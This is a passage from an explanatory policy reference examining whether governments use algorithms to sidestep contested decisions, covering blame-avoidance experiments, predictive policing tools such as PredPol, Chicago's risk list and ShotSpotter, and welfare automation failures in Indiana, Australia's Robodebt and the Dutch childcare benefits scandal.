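A simpler explanation is that agencies have more work than their staff can do. Smuha notes in *The use of algorithmic systems by public administrations* that many of the advantages of these systems come from finding information and processing data faster, which can save money and improve services. An agency with more claims than its investigators can check has to choose among them, whether by drawing lots, relying on hunches or using a risk score. A manager may pick the score because it finds more fraud per investigator, without thinking about politics.

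Efficiency can also be popular. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tested this in a British survey experiment with scenarios about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Describing AI's efficiency gains raised people's trust in government but also made them feel that citizens had less control. Some politicians may therefore adopt AI to claim credit, a motive Weaver thought weaker than avoiding blame.

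Agencies also copy one another. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations unsure of what works tend to imitate others that seem successful. From outside, this looks just like Hood's herding. A county may buy its neighbour's program because it expects the program to work, or because it doesn't want to be blamed alone if the program fails.

A staff shortage explains well why an agency buys a system, but less well why nobody debates its settings. Even an understaffed agency could ask its board to vote on a threshold, though managers may not know there is anything to vote on if the vendor set it. The shortage may also result from an earlier political decision about how much to spend.

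### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things about how an agency buys a system and what it does afterwards:

| Evidence | Avoiding a decision | Lack of capacity | Supply or imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes and emails | Officials discuss the dispute and prefer not to rule on it | Officials discuss backlogs, vacancies and costs | Officials discuss a grant, a sales pitch or a neighbour's system |
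| Tender documents | Officials know the error rates are contentious but leave them to bidders | The agency asks mainly for speed and savings | The agency copies a vendor's or another agency's specification |
| Timing | The purchase follows a public row or precedes an election | The purchase follows a rise in cases or a cut in staff | The purchase follows a new grant or a wave of purchases elsewhere |
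| More staff arrive | The agency still avoids debating the settings | The agency relies less on the system | Little changes while the funding lasts |

A single political row cannot establish why an agency automated. Officials seldom write down that they want to avoid an argument, and timing can be misleading. The death of a child known to social services, for example, may bring both a political row and a surge of new reports, so a system bought afterwards could be a response to either. A comparison of many agencies with similar caseloads and budgets would be more convincing. If those facing more local conflict bought more systems and left more of the settings to vendors, capacity alone would not explain the pattern.

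The documents may not exist, as researchers found when they asked American agencies for records of their algorithms. A missing record could mean that an agency was avoiding a decision, or that an overworked office didn't keep one on file.

### Does the public blame officials less?

Officials who automate to avoid blame may still be blamed. Two American survey experiments tested a case much like Surden's. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

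In the first experiment, with 2,765 respondents, a judge who followed the algorithm received more blame than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. Rejecting its advice raised blame by about 6%. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge. Blame did not differ significantly when the advice came from a probation officer instead. In the second experiment, with 1,423 respondents, the effects were smaller and not statistically significant. Respondents often commented that judges should use their own judgement. The safest conclusion is that following an algorithm did not protect the judge from blame.

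A Dutch experiment had a similar result for public bodies. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people and found that they held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. They did hold an organisation more responsible when it had built the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. Buying a system may therefore shift some blame even if automating a decision does not, and many agencies buy their systems.

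Results from China differ. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) presented 1,098 citizens with administrative errors and found that they blamed the authorities less when AI had made or assisted the decision. But the effect may not be specific to machines. *Citizen blame attributions for government fiscal crises* (Wei, Petrovsky and Ni), another Chinese experiment, found that people blamed leaders less when professional experts played a larger role in budgeting.

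Other experiments measure outrage or punishment. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* found that people were less angry at a company when its algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less willing to find the company legally liable.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or those of a substitute would determine another person's pay. The substitute was another participant in one group and an equally accurate algorithm in the other. The person affected could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

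After a failure, people in the machine group gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had relied on the algorithm and €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own work. In the human group, the corresponding figures were €0.83 and €0.73. Only the first gap was statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether it was larger than the second. There was also little evidence that people delegated more to take advantage of the higher payments. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be chance.

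Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, also used real money. People punished selfish behaviour less if the person had received advice to be selfish, and it made no difference whether the advice came from AI or a human. However, they held those who followed AI advice more responsible than those who followed human advice. Leib and colleagues also cite evidence that experienced managers who want to share responsibility prefer human advisers to algorithms. If officials think the same way, those who want to share responsibility would prefer a consultant to an algorithm.

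Older forms of blame avoidance have a mixed record too. Hood and colleagues' study of failures in the school exam systems of Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002 cast doubt on the idea that delegation protects ministers from criticism. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because the public saw them as better leaders.

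So automation doesn't reliably protect officials from blame once people know about a mistake and who was in charge. Participants in the experiments were told both, whereas a claimant under investigation may not know that a score exists. The experiments also measured only blame for a bad outcome, not whether voters punish a legislature for leaving a contested threshold to a vendor. Even if an algorithm doesn't protect a judge from blame after a fatal crash, it could still let the legislature avoid voting on how much risk judges should accept.

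## Have prediction and detection tools replaced the argument over how to police?

Americans disagree about how much policing they want, who the police should stop, which offences deserve attention and who should control the department. In 2011 New York City police made about 685,000 stops, and nearly nine in ten led to no arrest or summons. City leaders said the stops kept guns off the street. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the police were violating the rights of Black and Hispanic residents. But people can want fairer policing without wanting less of it. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 2020, after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as before.

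Crime prediction seemed to offer a way around some of the argument over how to police. According to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the law professor Andrew Ferguson told a workshop that promoters had presented it as objective and efficient, and particularly as an answer to racial bias. A chief accused of sending officers to Black neighbourhoods out of prejudice could point to a forecast. But a forecast of burglaries doesn't show whether police should prioritise burglary, or what an officer should do on arrival.

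### Forecasting places

The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the country, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), a review by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. PredPol is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, because a burglary similarly tends to raise the risk of another one nearby for a while.

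Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe how it works. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* as

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μₙ is the box's long-run rate, estimated from the past year's records. The sum covers each earlier crime in the box, and *tᵢ* is the time that crime happened. Each crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and the extra risk then fades at a speed set by ω. One crime leads to θ more on average, so if θ were 0.2, five burglaries would lead to one more. The software ranks the boxes and shows officers the top 20 for each shift. It uses only the times and places of recorded crimes, with no data on race or income.

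Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm separately chose 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which set officers received. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew that two methods were in use. The trial covered 510 days.

In separate tests of accuracy, the algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. Patrols that used the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*. The effect of the analysts' boxes was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

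The trial randomised the maps but not how long officers spent in the boxes, and the 7.4% figure depends on how crime varied with patrol time. Officers visited the boxes when they were free, which was probably more often on quiet days, and this could make patrols look more effective than they were. That would make both methods look better, so it doesn't readily explain why the algorithm did better than the alternative. The R Street Institute also points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

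A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, was less encouraging. In 2012 the city's police built their own model, which produced maps that coloured a block orange if it had a 40–60% chance of a property crime in the next month and red if the chance was higher. Three districts used these maps and three used ordinary maps of recent crimes, and both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, found no evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and police effort on the trial fell by more than 60% between the first month and the last.

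The Shreveport commanders used the same kind of map differently. One command sent pairs of officers to look for people breaking local ordinances, ask them about recent burglaries and explain how to send in tips. The other concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its officers also had to answer ordinary calls. Property crime fell 35% relative to the control districts during the first four months under the first command, and did not change significantly under the second. RAND could not tell whether the tactics, the extra hours or something else made the difference. The department had planned monthly meetings to agree on a strategy, but they never took place.

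In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, compared about 23,600 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there and found that fewer than 100 matched. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the software, so patrols probably didn't prevent many of the predicted crimes. But crime is rare in any one small box during a single shift, so even a good forecast would usually miss. A comparison with boxes chosen by an analyst, like the one in Los Angeles, would have been more informative.

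The R Street Institute's verdict is "adopt with caution". A 2024 review it cites screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence. Where such prediction has worked, it has mostly sent officers to places where crime was already concentrated, so it's hard to say what an algorithm adds to "a well-drawn pin map". The institute prefers risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as vacant buildings, liquor stores and bus stops. A city that knows a vacant building is part of the problem can repair it instead of sending a patrol. This gives people who want fewer police and people who want less crime an option to discuss that a forecast of location alone does not.

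### How records can mislead a forecast

Police records show where officers found crime or where someone reported it. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers have patrolled A more, so the records list 20 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department sends its one patrol car out in proportion to the records, so it visits A twice as often as B. In each district, one visit in ten turns up a crime.

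Over 300 days the car will visit A about 200 times and find 20 crimes, and visit B about 100 times and find 10. The records now list 40 crimes in A and 20 in B. Anyone who checks the forecast will find that it did well, since the car found twice as many crimes in A as in B, the ratio predicted from the records.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that more data of this kind will not correct the mistake. The share of patrols sent to A eventually settles at a random level, and the odds of each level depend only on the starting records. In this example, A still receives two-thirds of patrols on average and has only about a 3% chance of ending up with half or fewer. If the department always sent the car to the top-ranked district, it would never visit B again.

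Small real differences in crime can also produce large differences in patrols. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, because each visit there adds slightly more to the records, which leads to more visits.

These results assume that the police learn of crimes only by being there. Reports from residents arrive wherever the patrol car is, so they pull the forecast back towards the truth. With equal crime and equal reporting, they eventually correct it completely. With rates of 10% and 11%, a proportionate share for the first district would be 47.6% of patrols, and the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives these long-run shares:

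| Weight on crimes that officers discover | Patrols sent to the 10% district |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

The danger of predictive policing depends heavily on which offences a department predicts. Police usually learn of burglaries and car thefts from the victims, but they find most drug offences by looking for them. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into PredPol's published algorithm. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The simulation is a strong argument against predicting drug crime this way, but it is weaker evidence about PredPol's use in Los Angeles, where it predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

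Ensign and colleagues also propose giving less weight to crimes discovered in places where the model already sends many patrols. This can correct an estimate of where crime happens, but it doesn't address whether officers should be looking for drugs at all.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, but the comparison is a good one because the days were randomly assigned. It supports the claim that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts it replaced. But if Los Angeles already policed Black and Latino residents unfairly, we would expect much the same result, because the algorithm and the analysts both worked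 from the department's records. The trial also lasted only five to eight months in each division, which may be too short for a feedback loop to show.

### A list of people

Chicago's police department tried to predict who would be involved in shootings. The first version of its Strategic Subject List used arrest records to trace social ties. A person's score went up if someone they had been arrested with later became a homicide victim, or if the victim had been arrested with one of those associates. In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders 426 names.

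*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND study, followed the people on the list for a year. The department had adjusted the list by hand and left off some people with similar scores, which gave the researchers a comparison group. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that figure is based on only nine arrests.

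The model did find people in danger. During the year, 0.7% of those on the list died by homicide, compared with 0.003% of Chicagoans without a criminal record. But they made up only three of the city's 405 homicide victims, so preventing every death on the list would hardly have changed the total.

Saunders and colleagues found that headquarters gave commanders almost no guidance about what to do with the names on the list. Most commanders told their officers to make contact, and people on the list became about 50% more likely to have a recorded contact with the police. The department also said that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The first model, however, estimated who was likely to become a *victim*. Officers were deciding in practice whether to protect such people or treat them as suspects, a serious question about policing that nobody had yet openly asked.

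How the police use the list also affects how accurate it has to be. The developers of a later version reported that 29% of its 400 top-scoring people became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Being wrong about the other 71% does little harm if the police offer those 400 people help finding work, but it is much harder to defend if officers keep turning up at their homes.

By July 2018 about 399,000 people had a risk score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The model scored anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a non-violent misdemeanour, but it did not score gunshot victims with no arrests. Arrests counted even if a court later acquitted the person. The scores were not updated for nearly two and a half years. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores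 were gang members or associates, but the department's data showed that 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

Officers visited some of these people to deliver a formal warning, and those who were warned could face harsher charges if they were later arrested. The department retired the model in November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. It had spent $3.8 million in grants and had no plan for paying for the model with its own money. Officers continued the visits, using names from other sources.

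The R Street Institute compares two other ways of using a list of people at high risk. In focused deterrence, police and community groups warn the people at highest risk and offer them services, and most of the two dozen evaluations in one review found that violence fell. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to pick likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said their leaders wanted to pressure targets until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office agreed to pay them $105,000 and end the programme permanently.

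### Listening for gunshots

ShotSpotter, now a product of the company SoundThinking, uses microphones on roofs and poles to locate gunfire. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang a tenth of a second before another, the source was about 34 metres closer to the first. The points that fit that description form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the shot came from where the curves cross. Software then separates gunfire from fireworks and backfiring engines, and a person at the company listens to the recording before alerting the police.

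Supporters of gunshot detection have a good reason for wanting it. The economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac estimated in 2016 that only about 12% of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call, though they relied on ShotSpotter, a detection system, to count the incidents. In neighbourhoods where people don't call, a microphone may be the only way police can learn of a shooting. Opponents ask why people have stopped calling, and how it affects a neighbourhood when officers keep arriving expecting a gunman.

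Chicago's inspector general reviewed 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that only 9.1% led to evidence of a gun crime. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that police had confirmed 122 of 940 alerts from June 2023 as shootings, or 13%. These figures show how seldom alerts led officers to evidence of a shooting, but they don't measure how accurately the system detects gunfire, because a gunman can leave before the police arrive and take the casings with him. A 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect of ShotSpotter on gun homicides.

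Chicago's inspector general also found that officers cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone there. The city had installed the microphones mainly in districts where most residents are Black or Latino. Their placement therefore made it easier for police to stop some residents than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Body cameras in Washington, DC

Some technological fixes for a crisis of trust, such as police body cameras, don't involve prediction. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, witnesses disagreed about what had happened, and there was no video. Protesters, police chiefs and President Obama all supported body cameras. Reformers expected officers to behave better on film, and officers expected protection from false complaints, so people who disagreed about the police could agree on buying cameras.

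Washington, DC, ran the largest early test of body cameras. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned cameras to about half of 2,224 officers and followed them for at least seven months. Officers with cameras used force about as often as officers without them, and the number of complaints did not differ significantly. An earlier trial in Rialto, California, had found much less force on shifts with cameras, but Rialto's police force was much smaller.

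The Washington result may understate the cameras' effect, since officers without cameras often worked next to colleagues who had them. A recording can still settle what happened in a particular case, but people then have to decide whether the officer's actions were justified, who may watch the footage and whether the officer keeps the job.

### Stops and reports in 2026

Standalone prediction products such as PredPol have largely disappeared, and the R Street Institute finds that companies now sell similar functions inside larger packages. Federal agencies have gone further than PredPol did. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme, first reported by the Associated Press, in which AI searches records from automated licence-plate readers for "suspicious" driving patterns and officers pull over the cars it flags.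 In September 2025 an officer told a woman on a road trip across several states that she had been stopped because of her driving pattern. The Department of Homeland Security also flags people from their financial activity, and Techdirt's *predictive policing* page recounts a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units pass such leads to local police.

PredPol showed officers where to drive, but they still had to see something suspicious before stopping anyone. These newer programmes use the pattern to select drivers. Laperruque also cites an immigration officer who testified that a software lead had prompted a raid and that he did not know what evidence lay behind it. A person was involved in the process, but without that evidence he had no way to judge the recommendation.

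Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, writes that police departments also increasingly use AI to draft reports from body-camera footage, and to search video, jail calls and social media. Much of the drafting is clerical, but a report is often the first thing a prosecutor reads about an arrest, and an officer who corrects a fluent draft may remember the event differently from one who writes the report from scratch. California now requires officers to disclose when AI drafted a report and to keep the first draft.

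### The case for AI as a tool of reform

Alex Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics for the New York police, thinks AI could help reformers. In *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (2026), he points out that many of New York's reforms have stalled. The federal monitor still finds problems with police stops, and a programme meant to divert some emergency calls away from the police fails to reach many eligible callers. He accepts that politics and short staffing are part of the reason, but says reform also creates "information burdens", because busy staff have to examine each case more closely and consider alternatives to what they usually do. Hiring enough people to do this would cost more than the city can afford.

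His argument is strongest where someone with authority has already settled the aim. A court has ruled on New York's stops, so software that helped supervisors check more of them would help carry out that ruling. Similarly, California's legislature required prosecutors to make their first charging decision without knowing the suspect's race, and Chohlas-Wood had earlier helped develop software that removes such details from police reports. Where a city has not decided how many stops it wants, faster review will not settle the question, and the same software could help a department make more stops with the same staff.

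### Has the argument stopped?

Place-based prediction only partly meets this reference's four conditions for standing in for a decision. People disagree about where and how to police, and few authorities had decided how their departments should use forecasts. When Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, looked for public rules on predictive policing in 2016, it found them only in Chicago. But the maps left much undecided, as the two Shreveport commands showed, and they did not end the debate. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after years of protest and lawsuits over records, though its police chief blamed the budget. Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year.

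Chicago's list comes closer to replacing the argument over how to police. The police and their contractors decided that an arrest without a conviction should count against someone, and commanders decided what to do with the names. The public argument continued, with newspapers asking whether the list was racial profiling. But the programme ended when its grant did, without a public vote on whether the police should keep such a list.

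Detection tools made people in Chicago and Austin, Texas, argue about policing more openly than before. Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor in 2023, and he switched the system off in September 2024 although most of the city council wanted to keep it. Austin officials let a contract for licence-plate readers lapse in 2025 after residents objected to the surveillance. But people in both cities argued mainly about a contract, and Chicago still has to decide how its police should respond to gunfire that nobody reports.

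The Border Patrol's stops fit the four conditions best. Congress has not openly decided that an unusual route is reason enough to pull someone over, but the software works on that assumption. Laperruque explains that officers have concealed the real reason for such stops, which came out only when drivers asked questions or went to court. While the programme was secret, hardly anyone outside the government could demand a decision about it.

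## What happened when welfare agencies automated disputes over who deserves support?

Legislatures vote on who qualifies for welfare and how much they get, but people still disagree about how generous support should be, what it should cost, and whether officials should trust the people who claim it. The Royal Commission that investigated Australia's Robodebt scheme described two opposed mindsets in an overview reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In one, people accept that many citizens will need income support at some point and provide it willingly. In the other, people regard recipients as a "drag on the national economy" and look for ways to cut their support.

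The disagreement over who deserves support has practical consequences when a record is missing. Suppose a claimant says she earned nothing in March and the agency can't confirm it. The agency can pay her and risk paying too much, or refuse and risk leaving an eligible family without money. A caseworker might sort this out with a phone call. An automated system needs a standing rule for missing payslips and unanswered letters, and whoever writes that rule decides what the claimant has to prove and what the agency has to prove.

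Agencies have good reasons to want automated checks for overpayments. The British government estimates that it overpays more than £9 billion in benefits a year because of fraud and mistakes by claimants and officials. In Australia, a comparison of tax and benefit records for three financial years found 866,857 possible overpayments, but before Robodebt, officials examined only about 20,000 files a year. Late discovery can also hurt claimants, who may have to repay money they spent years ago.

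### Indiana

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, describes Indiana's eligibility system in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Governor Mitch Daniels considered the state's welfare offices slow, wasteful and open to fraud, and he could cite a case in which caseworkers had helped members of an Indianapolis church steal benefits. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract, worth about $1.16 billion, with a group of companies led by IBM. About 1,500 state employees moved to one of the contractors.

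Until then, one caseworker had usually handled a family's case from start to finish. Under the new system, people applied online or through a call centre and sent their documents to a central office for scanning. Whichever worker was free took the next task in the queue. The system started in 12 counties in October 2007 and eventually covered 59 of the state's 92.

Between 2006 and 2008 Indiana denied more than a million applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash benefits, 54% more than in the previous three years. Many of the denial letters cited "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". That could mean an unsigned form, a missed telephone interview, or a document that the applicant had sent but the scanning office had not attached to the right case. By Eubanks's account, the number of these unattached documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 in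 February 2009. The state cut off Omega Young of Evansville from Medicaid after she missed a renewal appointment because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before her appeal succeeded.

The error rate is better evidence than the rise in denials because, as IBM pointed out, the recession and the floods of 2008 brought in more applications. The share of food stamp cases that the state got wrong rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, mostly because it refused people who qualified.

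Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009 and called the plan a flawed concept that hadn't worked in practice. The state brought back some local caseworkers and kept parts of the technology. The state and IBM then sued each other for years, and in 2017 a judge ordered IBM to pay about $78 million, after deducting what the state owed the company.

Indiana ended up with something close to a rule that a sick woman loses her insurance when an office mislays her paperwork. Hardly any legislator would have voted for that. It happened because the state had long required applicants to cooperate, and in the automated system no one person knew whether they had. Caseworkers used to know, but Daniels suspected them of fraud and favouritism. Removing their discretion made it harder for them to help claimants as well as to cheat on their behalf.

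### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, recalculated welfare benefits using simple division, without artificial intelligence. Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers reported wages to the tax office as totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records and asked people to explain any mismatch online. If someone didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over every fortnight in the period and recalculated the benefit.

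Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. For the other half she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. (Real benefits had more complicated rules.) She earns 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit "due" after averaging |
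| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | – |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$0 |

An income of A$1,000 would have reduced her benefit by A$500, to zero. So the system calculates that she was overpaid A$500 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$6,500, although she owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% penalty for failing to report her income correctly, raising the demand to A$7,150.

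The annual total is right, but averaging moves half of it from the months when she supported herself into the months when she couldn't. Much the same happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student payment, as the policy researcher Peter Whiteford recounts on Austaxpolicy. Her test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the debts were unlawful.

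Averaging did harm because few recipients earned the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Governments had spent decades changing the rules to encourage recipients to take casual work, which made averaging wrong more often.

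Officials had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. When records didn't match, a compliance officer would look at the file, call the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Robodebt passed that work to recipients. According to the overview that barnoldlaw reproduces, people had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

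Many people never responded, because they had moved or no longer checked an old account. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded, in a passage included in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that officials could therefore have expected about 60% of reviews to end in a probably inaccurate debt. The full online system started in September 2016 and soon sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of reviews officers had previously done in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through it had a debt based on averaging.

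The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It took the money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Several people died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Who knew

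Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said none was needed. It avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging, and it falsely claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before.

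A bill to authorise the scheme would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received support for years. The Royal Commission wrote that such a bill "would certainly have encountered parliamentary and public opposition". Weaver's theory of blame avoidance predicts that politicians keep such questions off the agenda. There is seldom this much documentary evidence of that happening, and it took a royal commission to obtain it.

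The evidence is less clear about what each person intended. The Royal Commission found that Morrison "chose not to inquire" why the legal problem had vanished, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Neither faces prosecution, because some of the key admissions can't be used in a criminal trial. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the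 departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. A minister can fail in his duty to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so the two inquiries don't necessarily contradict each other.

By early 2017, nobody in charge could plausibly have missed the problem. Newspapers were reporting on many people with demonstrably false debts, and Australia's main welfare council had explained to Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, what was wrong with averaging. The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew many of the debts were likely to be inaccurate, and that he used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Officials gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging, and at first withheld the 2014 opinion. The scheme continued for another two and a half years.

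Robodebt doesn't quite meet this reference's second condition for standing in for a decision, which is that the body with authority hasn't openly decided the matter. Parliament had decided by law that payments should depend on people's actual fortnightly income, so that they would get help when they were short of money. The scheme substituted a harsher rule without asking Parliament to change the law.

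### What Australia has paid

The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund what it had collected, and in 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge who approved the settlement called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, and he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

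The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and the claimants' lawyers reopened the case to argue that officials had knowingly abused their powers. In June 2026 a second judge approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. He thought the case for deliberate or reckless misconduct was especially strong for the period after the start of 2017.

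People who repaid money they didn't owe can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government took, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, and relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a debt can also claim. The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

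About 125,000 people registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. That total seems to include the A$1.76 billion in withdrawn debts, which the government had no right to. Ministers had expected the wider package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

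Some of the people Robodebt contacted had been overpaid. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people covered by the 2021 settlement received nothing from it, because their debts were based on payslips, bank statements or other real evidence of income. Matching tax and benefit records was therefore a reasonable way to find cases worth checking, but the department wrongly treated a mismatch as proof of overpayment.

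The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said departments should explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that outside experts can examine them. It also said the government should consider setting up a body to audit such systems. Another recommendation, that every Cabinet proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, would have been more directly relevant in 2015.

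### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over about six years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Officials used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and Amnesty International later found that not having Dutch nationality raised a parent's risk score. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document one payment, often had to repay an entire year's allowance or more. Many went deep into debt, and in January 2021 the government resigned.

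Automation was only part of the cause. Politicians from most parties had demanded a tougher approach after a gang was caught claiming Dutch benefits for people brought in from Bulgaria, and for years the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments. An algorithm that picked families at random would have spread the suffering more evenly, but each family picked would still have faced the same ruinous demand. Dutch politicians had openly debated how strict to be, but the choice to make foreigners more likely to face that strictness was hidden in a risk model.

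### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it began designing a fraud model called Smart Check in 2019. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to avoid the same mistakes by testing for bias, taking outside advice, consulting a council of welfare recipients and giving journalists the model.

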